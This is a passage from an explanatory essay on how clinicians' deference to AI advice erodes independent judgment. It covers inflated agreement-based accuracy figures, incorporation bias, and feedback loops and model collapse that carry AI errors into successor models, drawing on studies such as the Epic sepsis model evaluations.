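Blind reading is hard to arrange because AI advice can influence doctors through their patients, even if the doctors don't use AI themselves. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients at a large Chinese public hospital access to a chatbot before they saw a physician. Across more than 10,000 visits, the chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the physicians' decisions shifted in the same directions.

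Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output keeps that first judgment independent but does little to protect the final one. In the study led by Pesapane, radiologists saw some of the altered AI ratings only after making their own. They then changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases, almost the same as the 36.1% when the AI's rating came first. A hospital that kept only the final report would lose most of the benefit of the blind reading.

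Revising a clinical judgment after consulting AI is often good for patients. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American clinicians work through written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The researchers had kept the first answers, so they could use them as a human baseline.

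The trial also showed that doctors can influence the AI's answers. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Neither the doctor nor the AI can catch the other's mistake by repeating it, so both should commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

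When the AI's answer is visible from the start, its influence depends partly on how it is presented. Xu and colleagues found that showing physicians the AI's diagnosis first, with a written explanation, increased the share they classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. Chance inflates that measure, but it would do so in either order. The physicians' final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy could easily miss the loss of independence.

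Editing and signing off rank last mainly because the record clearly shows human judgment only where someone has made a correction. A radiologist who leaves "no nodule" in an AI draft may have agreed with it or not noticed it. A physician at the New York hospital system NYU Langone warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that busy clinicians easily copy and paste text without realising what an error in it could lead to.

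A doctor may be able to sign off on an AI's answer without reading it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that human oversight of AI relies on people reviewing its output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. If a doctor approves every answer unread, the deference rate is 100% and the doctor's recorded errors are the same as the AI's.

### Three difficult cases

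When a doctor sees an AI's diagnosis, examines the patient thoroughly and agrees with it, that one case can't show whether the doctor was independent, because the definition concerns errors across many cases. Independence depends on how often the doctor would also have agreed if the AI had been wrong. An examination that yields facts the AI did not have, such as a lump the doctor can feel, will catch some of its errors. Looking again at the image the AI used will probably catch fewer, especially if the AI's answer affects where the doctor looks.

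The doctor's own explanation can help distinguish these situations. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing an assessment after seeing an AI's output. Some had changed a rating because the AI's output showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who becomes more confident for that reason has learned nothing new about the patient. Later evidence may not correct a mistaken view either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians can misread a treatment's results after an AI has misclassified the patients.

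A doctor who reads every scan without seeing the AI's answer still fails the definition if they learned radiology from reports that an AI had written. If the AI habitually called a certain kind of early tumour harmless, the doctor may have learned to do the same. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that people pick up an AI's bias and that warnings reduce the effect. The study's 175 participants were university students classifying tissue samples for an invented disease, so the study is only indirect evidence about years of medical training.

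Medical AI models learn some of their errors from doctors' labels, so the models and doctors were never fully independent. Blind reading can prevent the AI's answer from influencing the doctor in a particular case, but it can't remove habits that either has already learned from the other.

Finally, two doctors who read the same mammogram after seeing the same AI output can both be misled by its mistakes. Breast screening often uses two readers so that one can catch what the other misses. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists carry out double reading and consensus discussions first without AI and then with it.

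In the NHS figures, a typical reader working without the AI missed 29% of the cancers that the AI missed, so two such readers would both miss about 8% of them if their errors were independent. With the AI's output visible, a typical reader missed 61%, and two would both miss about 37%, even if nothing else linked their errors. Having two readers sign the report would then give much less protection than it appears to.

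### What premise 2 can claim

A doctor's judgment can keep some evidential value after the doctor has seen the AI's answer, so Premise 2 is too strong if it rules this out. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study still rated 45.5% of the images correctly, and each correct rating could have exposed an error. The experiments support the weaker claim that seeing the AI's answer usually makes a doctor's errors more like the AI's, by an amount that depends on the doctor's experience, how the answer is presented and the type of error.

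Researchers can measure how much AI advice influences a judgment, although they often use poor measures. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 18 studies that recorded what clinicians did with AI advice. Eight of them measured agreement with the AI, which is high whenever both are good at the task. Seven looked at whether clinicians changed their decisions, some with a measure called weight on advice. If a doctor first puts the risk of cancer at 20%, the AI says 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the doctor has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25.

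Weight on advice measures how far doctors move toward the AI's answer, but not whether they adopt its mistakes. To measure that, researchers need to compare doctors' error rates with and without the AI's answer on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. The difference was 32 percentage points for the cancers the AI missed in the NHS study, and zero for the very experienced aneurysm readers facing false alarms.

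A hospital could run such a test on old scans with established diagnoses and use the result to decide how much weight to give its doctors' agreement with the AI. It would need to repeat the test when the software or the staff changed, with some doctors reading the scans blind each time.

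## Why agreement with AI stops measuring its accuracy

Testing doctors on old scans takes time and money, while a hospital's records already show how often doctors end up agreeing with the AI. The hospital may therefore be tempted to treat a high rate of agreement as a sign of accuracy. Whether errors would persist unseen, as premise 4 says, depends largely on how that rate changes when doctors defer more to the AI.

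### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI answers yes or no on 1,000 cases and is right on 90% of them. A physician who reads the same cases without seeing the AI's answers gets 15% wrong, and the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. Both are right on 765 cases (0.90 × 0.85 × 1,000) and both are wrong on 15 (0.10 × 0.15 × 1,000). Because each case has only two possible answers, their answers match when both are wrong, so they agree on 780 cases, or 78%.

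The agreement rate understates the AI's accuracy by 12 percentage points, because the AI is right in 135 of the 220 disagreements. The physician is right in the other 85, and anyone who looks into those disagreements can discover the AI's errors.

Now suppose the physician adopts the AI's answer without judging the case in a share *d* of cases, picked without regard to difficulty, and judges the rest as before. Then:

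agreement = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.78

At a deference rate of 80%, agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.78, or 95.6%. The AI still gets 100 cases wrong.

| Deference rate | Agreement with the AI | AI errors exposed by a disagreement | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 85 | 1.9% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 51 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 17 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 10.0% |

As agreement rises, each answer the human and the AI agree on becomes less trustworthy. At a deference rate of about 55%, the agreement rate would happen to equal the AI's true accuracy, but nobody could tell this from the figure.

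At 80% deference, 11% of the physician's recorded answers are wrong instead of 15%, because the AI errs less often than the physician. This is good for patients, and someone checking the records against biopsies would find fewer errors, but the records are a much worse test of this particular AI.

Deference also hides changes in the AI's accuracy. If a software update doubled its errors to 200, agreement with a blind reader would fall from 78% to 71%, which somebody would probably notice. With 80% deference, it would fall only from 95.6% to 94.2%. If doctors' deference rate had also risen to 85%, agreement would barely change.

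A hospital that knew the deference rate and physicians' unaided error rate could calculate the AI's true accuracy of 90% from the 95.6% agreement rate. But the result is very sensitive to the deference rate, which hospitals rarely know. If the hospital believed that physicians deferred in 75% of cases instead of 80%, it would conclude that the AI was 96% accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for errors that two readers share. If the readers err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong at the rate:

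*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For readers with error rates of 10% and 5%, the shared errors can range from 0.5% of cases, if the errors are independent, to 5%, if the better reader errs only on cases the other also gets wrong. In the physician example, deferring on 80% of cases raises *ρ* from 0 to about 0.77.

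### When the AI helps set the standard

The 95.6% figure is correctly described as agreement. The problem gets worse if a developer treats the doctors' final diagnoses as the reference standard and reports the figure as accuracy. Statisticians call this error incorporation bias, because the test under study helps determine the answers it is scored against.

Incorporation bias makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. According to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it is common when the reference standard is a clinician's judgment, because clinicians often use the test result to reach their diagnosis. One of the review's examples is a study of how well scans detect a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from around the brain. The study counted a shunt as faulty if doctors decided to operate on it, and doctors normally look at scans before making that decision.

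A related problem, diagnostic review bias, arises when the reference standard is a separate test but the person reading it knows the result of the test being evaluated. This happens when a pathologist searches a biopsy harder because the AI flagged a tumour. If a radiologist signs the AI's draft report and a developer later uses that report to score the AI, the problem is incorporation bias, because the AI is scored partly against its own output.

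Researchers sometimes deliberately include the AI's own answers in the reference standard. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticise a study that compared a commercial AI with veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats. The study treated the majority opinion as correct and counted the AI's opinion as one of the votes. Whenever an even number of radiologists split equally, the AI's vote would decide the majority, and the AI would be marked correct.

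More often, the AI influences the labels used to judge it through people who have seen its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this can inflate a model's score. They asked crowdworkers to label 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

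The researchers then scored GPT-4 with the F1 measure, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided groups and 0.79 against groups that had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The assisted annotators also agreed with one another more, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators endorsed rose from 8% to 38% when those labels were already highlighted on the screen. The number of excerpts assigned to the theme "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a researcher's conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

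These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have improved their answers. An earlier study found a similar effect in experts, though it had only four. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had policy specialists assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. A GPT-4 model's topic labels were 44% correct when measured against the specialists' unaided work, but 71% correct when measured against work they did with its suggestions in view. The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, which would give developers a reason to collect labels this way.

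The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes this statistical problem in diagnostic testing. It advises developers who lack a reference standard to report "percent agreement" and to avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity. Two tests can agree and both be wrong. If they disagree, agreement figures alone don't show whether the new test is better or worse than the old one.

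The guidance also rejects the shortcut of investigating only disagreements and assuming that agreed answers are right. In the physician example, suppose the hospital orders a biopsy whenever the physician and the AI disagree. With blind reading, it would find 85 of the AI's 100 errors and estimate the AI's accuracy at 91.5%, close to the true 90%. With 80% deference, it would find only 17 errors and estimate 98.3%, and nothing in the results would alert the hospital to the problem.

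The FDA's remedy is to also check a random sample of the agreed cases. With 80% deference, a 5% sample would contain about 48 agreed cases, about four of them AI errors. Multiplying those four by 20 gives roughly 80 hidden errors, close to the true 83, though an estimate based on four cases is rough.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend the same precaution when one AI judges another's clinical notes, and they add that the people checking should not see the AI judge's verdict. They also show that overall agreement can mislead when failures are rare. In their constructed example, an AI judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes, yet the judge misses all five unsafe notes.

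### Estimating accuracy without knowing the right answers

Often there is no biopsy to check against, but the answers of several readers can sometimes be enough to estimate how often each one errs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method for doing this. It starts from a provisional set of answers, such as a majority vote, and uses it to estimate each reader's error rate. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the reliable readers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

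A simplified case shows why this is possible. If two readers err independently, and each errs equally often on "yes" and "no" cases, their agreement rate *A* depends only on their accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂:

2*A* − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but adding to the example a second physician who also reads blind gives three agreement rates, one for each pair of readers. The AI agrees with each physician 78% of the time, and the physicians agree with each other 74.5% of the time. Putting these rates into the equation gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.49 = 0.64 for the AI. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, which is the correct figure, and the calculation uses no known answers.

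Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease, by using both tests in two populations with different disease rates. Each population provides three independent numbers (how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is). The resulting six numbers are enough to estimate six unknowns (a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the prevalence of disease in each population). The tests must have the same error rates in both populations. They must also be better than guessing, because the data would fit equally well if every answer were reversed.

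Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied half the data.

Both methods assume that the readers' errors are independent given the true answer. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less plausible for a doctor and an AI looking at the same X-ray. The review *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference standard either was a reading of the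 same image the AI had analysed or could not be determined. A dentist reading the same X-ray as the AI will also miss inflammation that doesn't show on it.

Deference breaks the assumption. Suppose the two physicians in the example each adopt the AI's answer in 80% of cases, without consulting each other. Each then agrees with the AI 95.6% of the time, and they agree with each other 91.9% of the time. The same calculation now puts the AI's accuracy at 99.8% and each physician's at 95.8%, but the true figures are 90% and 89%. The estimates are too high because the calculation treats agreement among the three readers as evidence that they are right, when they agree mostly because the physicians adopted the AI's answer.

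Collecting more cases would not help. A hospital whose AI really was 99.8% accurate, and whose physicians judged independently with 95.8% accuracy, would see the same three agreement rates. Statisticians call accuracy unidentifiable in this situation because very different underlying conditions would produce the same data.

Recent work on AI evaluation has reached similar results in other settings. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that with only one annotator, infinitely many combinations of true answers and annotator errors produce the same labels, so those labels generally can't establish whether a model's stated probabilities are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, the scores and disagreements of a panel of AI judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

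Some statistical models allow for correlated errors. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, an analyst should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to specify in advance which ones err together. For doctors and AI, that would mean knowing who deferred, on which cases and how often. Without this knowledge the analyst has to guess, and the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different estimates of accuracy.

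A second AI isn't a good substitute for an independent physician either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 when they came from the same developer's family to 0.26 when they came from different developers' families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts.

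### Two reference standards for the same knees

The choice of reference standard can decide whether an AI appears to help people. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, in 50 knee X-rays. Each student read the X-rays once with an AI's help and once without, at least four weeks apart, and which came first was random. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the researchers had trained the AI on other images and labels from it. They chose the 50 X-rays so that the AI would be right on 35.

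The students' accuracy, scored against the repository's labels, rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the images without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. This panel could not clearly classify 23 of the 50 knees as healthy or diseased. On the 27 clear images, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the main analysis found no significant difference.

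Further analyses help explain the discrepancy. Most of the original gain came from the 23 images that the panel found unclear. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy, measured against the repository's labels, by 7.7 percentage points on those images, compared with 2.5 points on the clear ones. Where the panel saw no definite answer, the AI was steering students towards the repository's answer, which counted as an improvement under this measure.

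The AI may still have helped. A test on 27 images is less likely to detect a real effect than a test on 50, and a secondary analysis of the same data did find a significant gain. The gain on those 27 images was also not significant when measured against the repository's own labels, so the result changed mainly because the panel excluded the unclear knees. When the researchers put those knees back and counted them all as healthy, or all as diseased, the gain was still not significant.

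The panel was far from an ideal standard. Agreement among its three members was only 0.18 before they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their grades also showed somewhat more disease on average than the repository's, so the two standards may differ simply in their thresholds for each grade. Baltay and colleagues did not find that the AI shared the repository's errors on these images. The students had no medical training, so doctors might have reacted to the AI differently.

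The study is therefore poor evidence about how much AI helps people read knee X-rays. It better supports the claim that testing an AI against labels from the same source as its training labels can overstate its performance, even if the people who wrote those labels never saw the AI's output.

### Is an error-prone independent reader any better?

The knee panel points to the objection that independent judgments can be very noisy, and that a noisy reference standard is misleading too. Hui and Walter noted in 1980 that computer diagnosis looked worse than it was when researchers took a physician's diagnosis as correct. In the 1,000-case example, the blind physician's 78% is further from the AI's true accuracy than the deferring physician's 95.6%, so a hospital that cares about accurate figures might prefer the deferring physician.

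But the hospital can correct the blind physician's figure. If it knows that the physician errs 15% of the time, perhaps from past cases with biopsies, it can put the 78% agreement and the physician's 85% accuracy into the equation for two readers and get 90% accuracy for the AI. If it doesn't know the physician's error rate, a second blind reader can supply the missing information. To correct the deferring physician's figure, the hospital would also need to know how often that physician defers.

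Independent noise also does less harm when a hospital compares two systems, because it affects both. Suppose a rival AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, half as many as the current one, and that its errors are independent of everyone else's. The blind physician would agree with the rival on 81.5% of cases and with the current AI on 78%, so the better system would score higher. But if the hospital scores both against the records of a physician who defers to the current AI 80% of the time, the current AI gets 95.6% and the rival gets 85.1%, so the hospital would keep the worse system.

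*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference standard usually caused only limited bias in the measured difference between two tests' sensitivity and specificity. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference standard's errors and the other's did not. An established AI and a new one are in this position when both are judged against the records of doctors who have seen only the established AI's answers.

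But even blind readers can share errors with an AI, as the Thai graders did, and a modest overlap is enough to make the correction inaccurate. Suppose the blind physician still gets 150 cases wrong, but 40 of them are among the AI's 100 errors instead of the 15 expected by chance. The two would agree on 83% of cases, and the correction would put the AI's accuracy at 97% instead of the true 90%. A hospital that relies on blind readers therefore still needs to use other means to check some of the cases where the reader and the AI agree.

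A few shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth. A doctor and an AI that had both learned to call a certain kind of early tumour harmless would also give consistent answers, and it would take a biopsy or the later course of the disease to show that they were wrong.

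## How a model's errors pass to its successors

An unnoticed error can end up in the training data for the next model. For example, a developer may retrain a model on recent hospital records that partly reflect what the current model led doctors to write. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data used to train or test its successors. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, pointed out that clinicians who act on an imperfect model's predictions change the data from which later models learn.

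Such a loop can have three results, which people often confuse. In degradation, each new model is less accurate than the last. In stagnation, new models stop improving, although better data would have improved them. In error lock-in, a systematic error persists across models because the new data repeat it, even if the models get better at everything else. Premise 4, that present errors persist unseen without independent judgments, mainly concerns lock-in, but the most alarming experiments are about degradation.

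### Labels that repeat the model's answer

Suppose that an AI always calls a certain kind of early tumour harmless, perhaps because its training data contained very few examples. Physicians who judge these cases themselves recognise the tumour 85% of the time, like the physician in the 1,000-case example. If they defer to the AI at a rate of *d*, the share of these patients who get the correct label is:

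(1 − *d*) × 0.85

The next model learns from these labels. If it can't tell these patients apart, it matches the most labels by giving them all the most common one. It therefore keeps the error only if fewer than half the labels are correct, which happens once the deference rate passes about 41%.

| Deference rate | Correct labels if the AI misses this tumour | Correct labels if the AI recognises it |
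|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 68% | 88% |
| 41% | 50% | 91% |
| 60% | 34% | 94% |
| 80% | 17% | 97% |

When doctors defer to the AI in more than 41% of cases, whether the next model recognises the tumour depends on which AI the hospital started with. At 60% deference, a hospital whose AI misses the tumour collects labels that are 34% correct, and the next model inherits the error. A hospital whose AI recognises the tumour collects labels that are 94% correct. Below 41% deference, a single round of retraining removes the error.

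Even at 80% deference, some correct labels remain, but they are hard to notice. In the 1,000-case example, the physician and the AI disagree on 44 cases at that rate. If 20 of the 1,000 patients have this tumour, only three or four of the disagreements will involve it, and a developer could easily mistake those for errors by the physician.

The 41% figure rests on three simplifying assumptions: the developer trains only on the new labels, nobody corrects them after a biopsy, and the model answers yes or no. Many models instead estimate a probability, and the clinic decides how high it must be before a patient sees a specialist. At 80% deference, a model would put these patients' probability of a tumour at about 17%, so a screening programme that referred everyone above 10% would still refer them. At that cutoff, the error would persist only if deference exceeded 88%.

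*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reaches a related conclusion from a general analysis and experiments on images and text. It finds that retraining amplifies a bias less when the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that it gives each answer as often as the answer appears in its data. In the tumour example, a model that always gives the most common answer is never right for these patients, even though 17% of their labels are correct. A model that gave each answer as often as the labels do would be right for 17% of these patients after one round of retraining, 31% after two and 50% after four, and would slowly approach the physicians' 85%. Drawing diagnoses at random would not be acceptable in a clinic, but the comparison shows that lock-in depends on how a model turns its data into answers as well as on the physicians.

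Doctors probably defer more often on some cases than on others, and only their deference on this kind of tumour affects lock-in. If they defer on 80% of all cases but examine small tumours more carefully and defer on only 30% of those, about 60% of the labels will be correct and the next model won't inherit the error. But doctors also make more mistakes on hard cases. If they recognise only 60% of these tumours unaided, the deference rate needed for lock-in falls from 41% to 17%. If they recognise fewer than half, most labels will be wrong even if they never defer.

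Doctors may also defer more when the AI misses something. In the NHS mammography experiment, a typical reader detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when reading unaided, but 39% when shown the AI's output. Labels from these readings would have been mostly correct without the AI's output and mostly wrong with it. This is good evidence that experienced readers can cross the threshold, but 14 hand-picked cancers can't show how often they do so in ordinary screening.

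Medicine can have loops of this kind without any AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how beliefs about who gets a disease affect who receives the diagnosis. If doctors think a disease is rare in some group, they will diagnose it less often in that group, and the records will seem to confirm the belief. But doctors differ in their beliefs, so some will record the cases that others miss, whereas a single AI product can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals.

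### Orders that carry a doctor's suspicion

Doctors also influence a model through its inputs, the facts about a patient that it uses to calculate an answer. A hospital record lists the tests and drugs that doctors have ordered, and an order often shows what the doctor suspects.

The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model made by the medical records company Epic. Epic's software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The model's first version gave every hospital patient a new risk score every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) checked these scores for 77,582 stays at the university's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

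The researchers tested how well the model did before doctors had begun to act. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can mean a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal definition. The middle column below uses the same measure as the surgical calculator's 94%, on which 0.5 is no better than chance.

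| Scores counted | Ability to rank patients by risk | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% |

Much of the Epic model's apparent skill came from the period after doctors had recognised the illness. Antibiotics were one of its inputs, so a doctor who started treatment raised the patient's risk score. But the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its performance score fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they counted only the time before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce early data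 may therefore explain more than half of the Epic model's decline, and its reliance on doctors' orders may explain the rest.

A model that uses doctors' suspicions can still be accurate, as long as the suspicions are the doctors' own. A doctor may order a blood culture because a patient looks grey or seems confused. The rest of the record may not mention these signs, so the order can give the model information it would otherwise lack. If doctors start ordering cultures because of AI alerts, the orders add no information beyond the alerts.

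Alerts from the first Epic model may have given no information about whether a patient had sepsis. Before doctors acted, about 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same as among all patients. If a doctor ordered a culture only because of such an alert, the order would not be evidence of sepsis, but a model trained on older records would still treat it as strong evidence. This would make that model less accurate even if every label in its training data were correct.

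The same orders can also affect the labels. A common definition of sepsis requires failing organs and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022. They consider the risk small, partly because sepsis rates stayed the same after the hospitals switched versions. But the hospitals were already using the first version's alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that those alerts had from the start.

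The second version is much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only the time before doctors acted. Epic had switched to a different type of model and let each hospital adjust it to the hospital's own past records. Some of those records may date from when the first version was sending alerts. If so, the second version improved on the first even though the first had influenced its training data.

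Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the circularity by running the second version silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. Clinicians never saw its scores, so the scores could not affect their orders. The model reached 0.89 under the definition described above, and did no worse when the researchers counted only the time before cultures or antibiotics. But it reached only 0.75 before the first lactate test, so some of its accuracy may still depend on doctors already being worried.

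Measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.86 for the second version when only each patient's highest score before sepsis began is used, but 0.62 when every score is counted. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by the same method and found the second better at every hospital, so the improvement is real, though the headline figures overstate performance.

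Epic's revision is good evidence that a model's faults need not pass to its successors. But in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

### Records that models write

When a model drafts the record itself, its omissions can pass to successors trained on that record. He et al. simulated an extreme form of this. They trained a language model on real clinical text and had it write a new collection of the same size. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only that collection, and repeated the cycle for four generations.

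One run used 790 real notes from several specialties and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The real notes contained 656 different medical terms, and the four successive generations of model-written notes contained 464, 379, 303 and 222. In another run, on radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled output by the fourth generation.

Computer scientists call this kind of decline model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Information about rare cases is lost most easily. If a finding belongs in one note in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 notes, there is a 37% chance that none will mention it, even if the model has learned its frequency perfectly. If none do, the next model trained on those notes has no example of the finding to learn from.

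He and colleagues also trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Every generation of the model received the same real images but learned from its predecessor's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when serious disease was present, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average detection of five dangerous conditions fell from 80% to 8%. The harm came from omissions, since the model did not invent more findings than before. The results for one of the five conditions, a collapsed lung, are contradictory. In one analysis detection fell to 30%, while in another the model reported the condition in 95% of all images. The overall trend is therefore more trustworthy than the figures for single diseases.

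Some ordinary quality checks would have missed the decline. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger language model and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled, which looks like an improvement. But much of the growth came from irrelevant words, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

The experiment differs from hospital practice in ways that probably speed up the decline, and He and colleagues describe their setting as accelerated. After the starting model, no generation trained on human-written text, and no doctor corrected the output before it became training data. In the radiology run, GPT-2 wrote each report from only the prompt "Findings:", so the reports described no actual patient. A hospital's drafting tool works from a real scan or consultation, and new patients keep adding facts to the record.

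Real inputs did not prevent the decline, though. The X-ray model worked from real images, and another model wrote discharge instructions from real patients' diagnoses and medicines. The second model's useful instructions, such as when to take a medicine or return to the clinic, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 per 1,000 words. The X-ray model may have declined partly because it searched for the most probable report, which favours common findings over rare ones. *Data Feedback Loops* found that models whose output resembles a random draw from their training data are often more stable.

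Doctors who read the drafts would also find degradation this severe hard to overlook. Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, which was evidently already weak, and 88% of the text from the last two generations. He et al. worry that busy doctors would let fluent but useless text through. Some might, but a hospital whose doctors had to rewrite most of every summary would probably stop using the tool. Doctors are more likely to miss the error if a model writes good summaries but always omits the same rare finding.

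He and colleagues also tested remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports per generation. They measured the fourth generation's perplexity on real reports, which is lower when a model predicts their wording better. The starting model scored about 5.4.

| Share of real reports in each generation's training data | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
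| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

By this measure, the first quarter of real data brought most of the benefit. But reports generated with 25% real data used only 43 different words, compared with 62 with no real data, so the model was much better at predicting varied reports than at writing them. He and colleagues conclude that at least half to three-quarters of the data may need to be real.

Generating more text did not help, and perplexity rose to 346.6 when the researchers increased the number of generated reports to 25,000 by the fourth generation. Filtering helped more. When they kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones, along with the most unusual real reports, the vocabulary at 25% real data rose from 43 words to 93. The filter needs real reports for comparison, so it can stretch a limited supply of human records but can't replace it.

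### Keeping the old records

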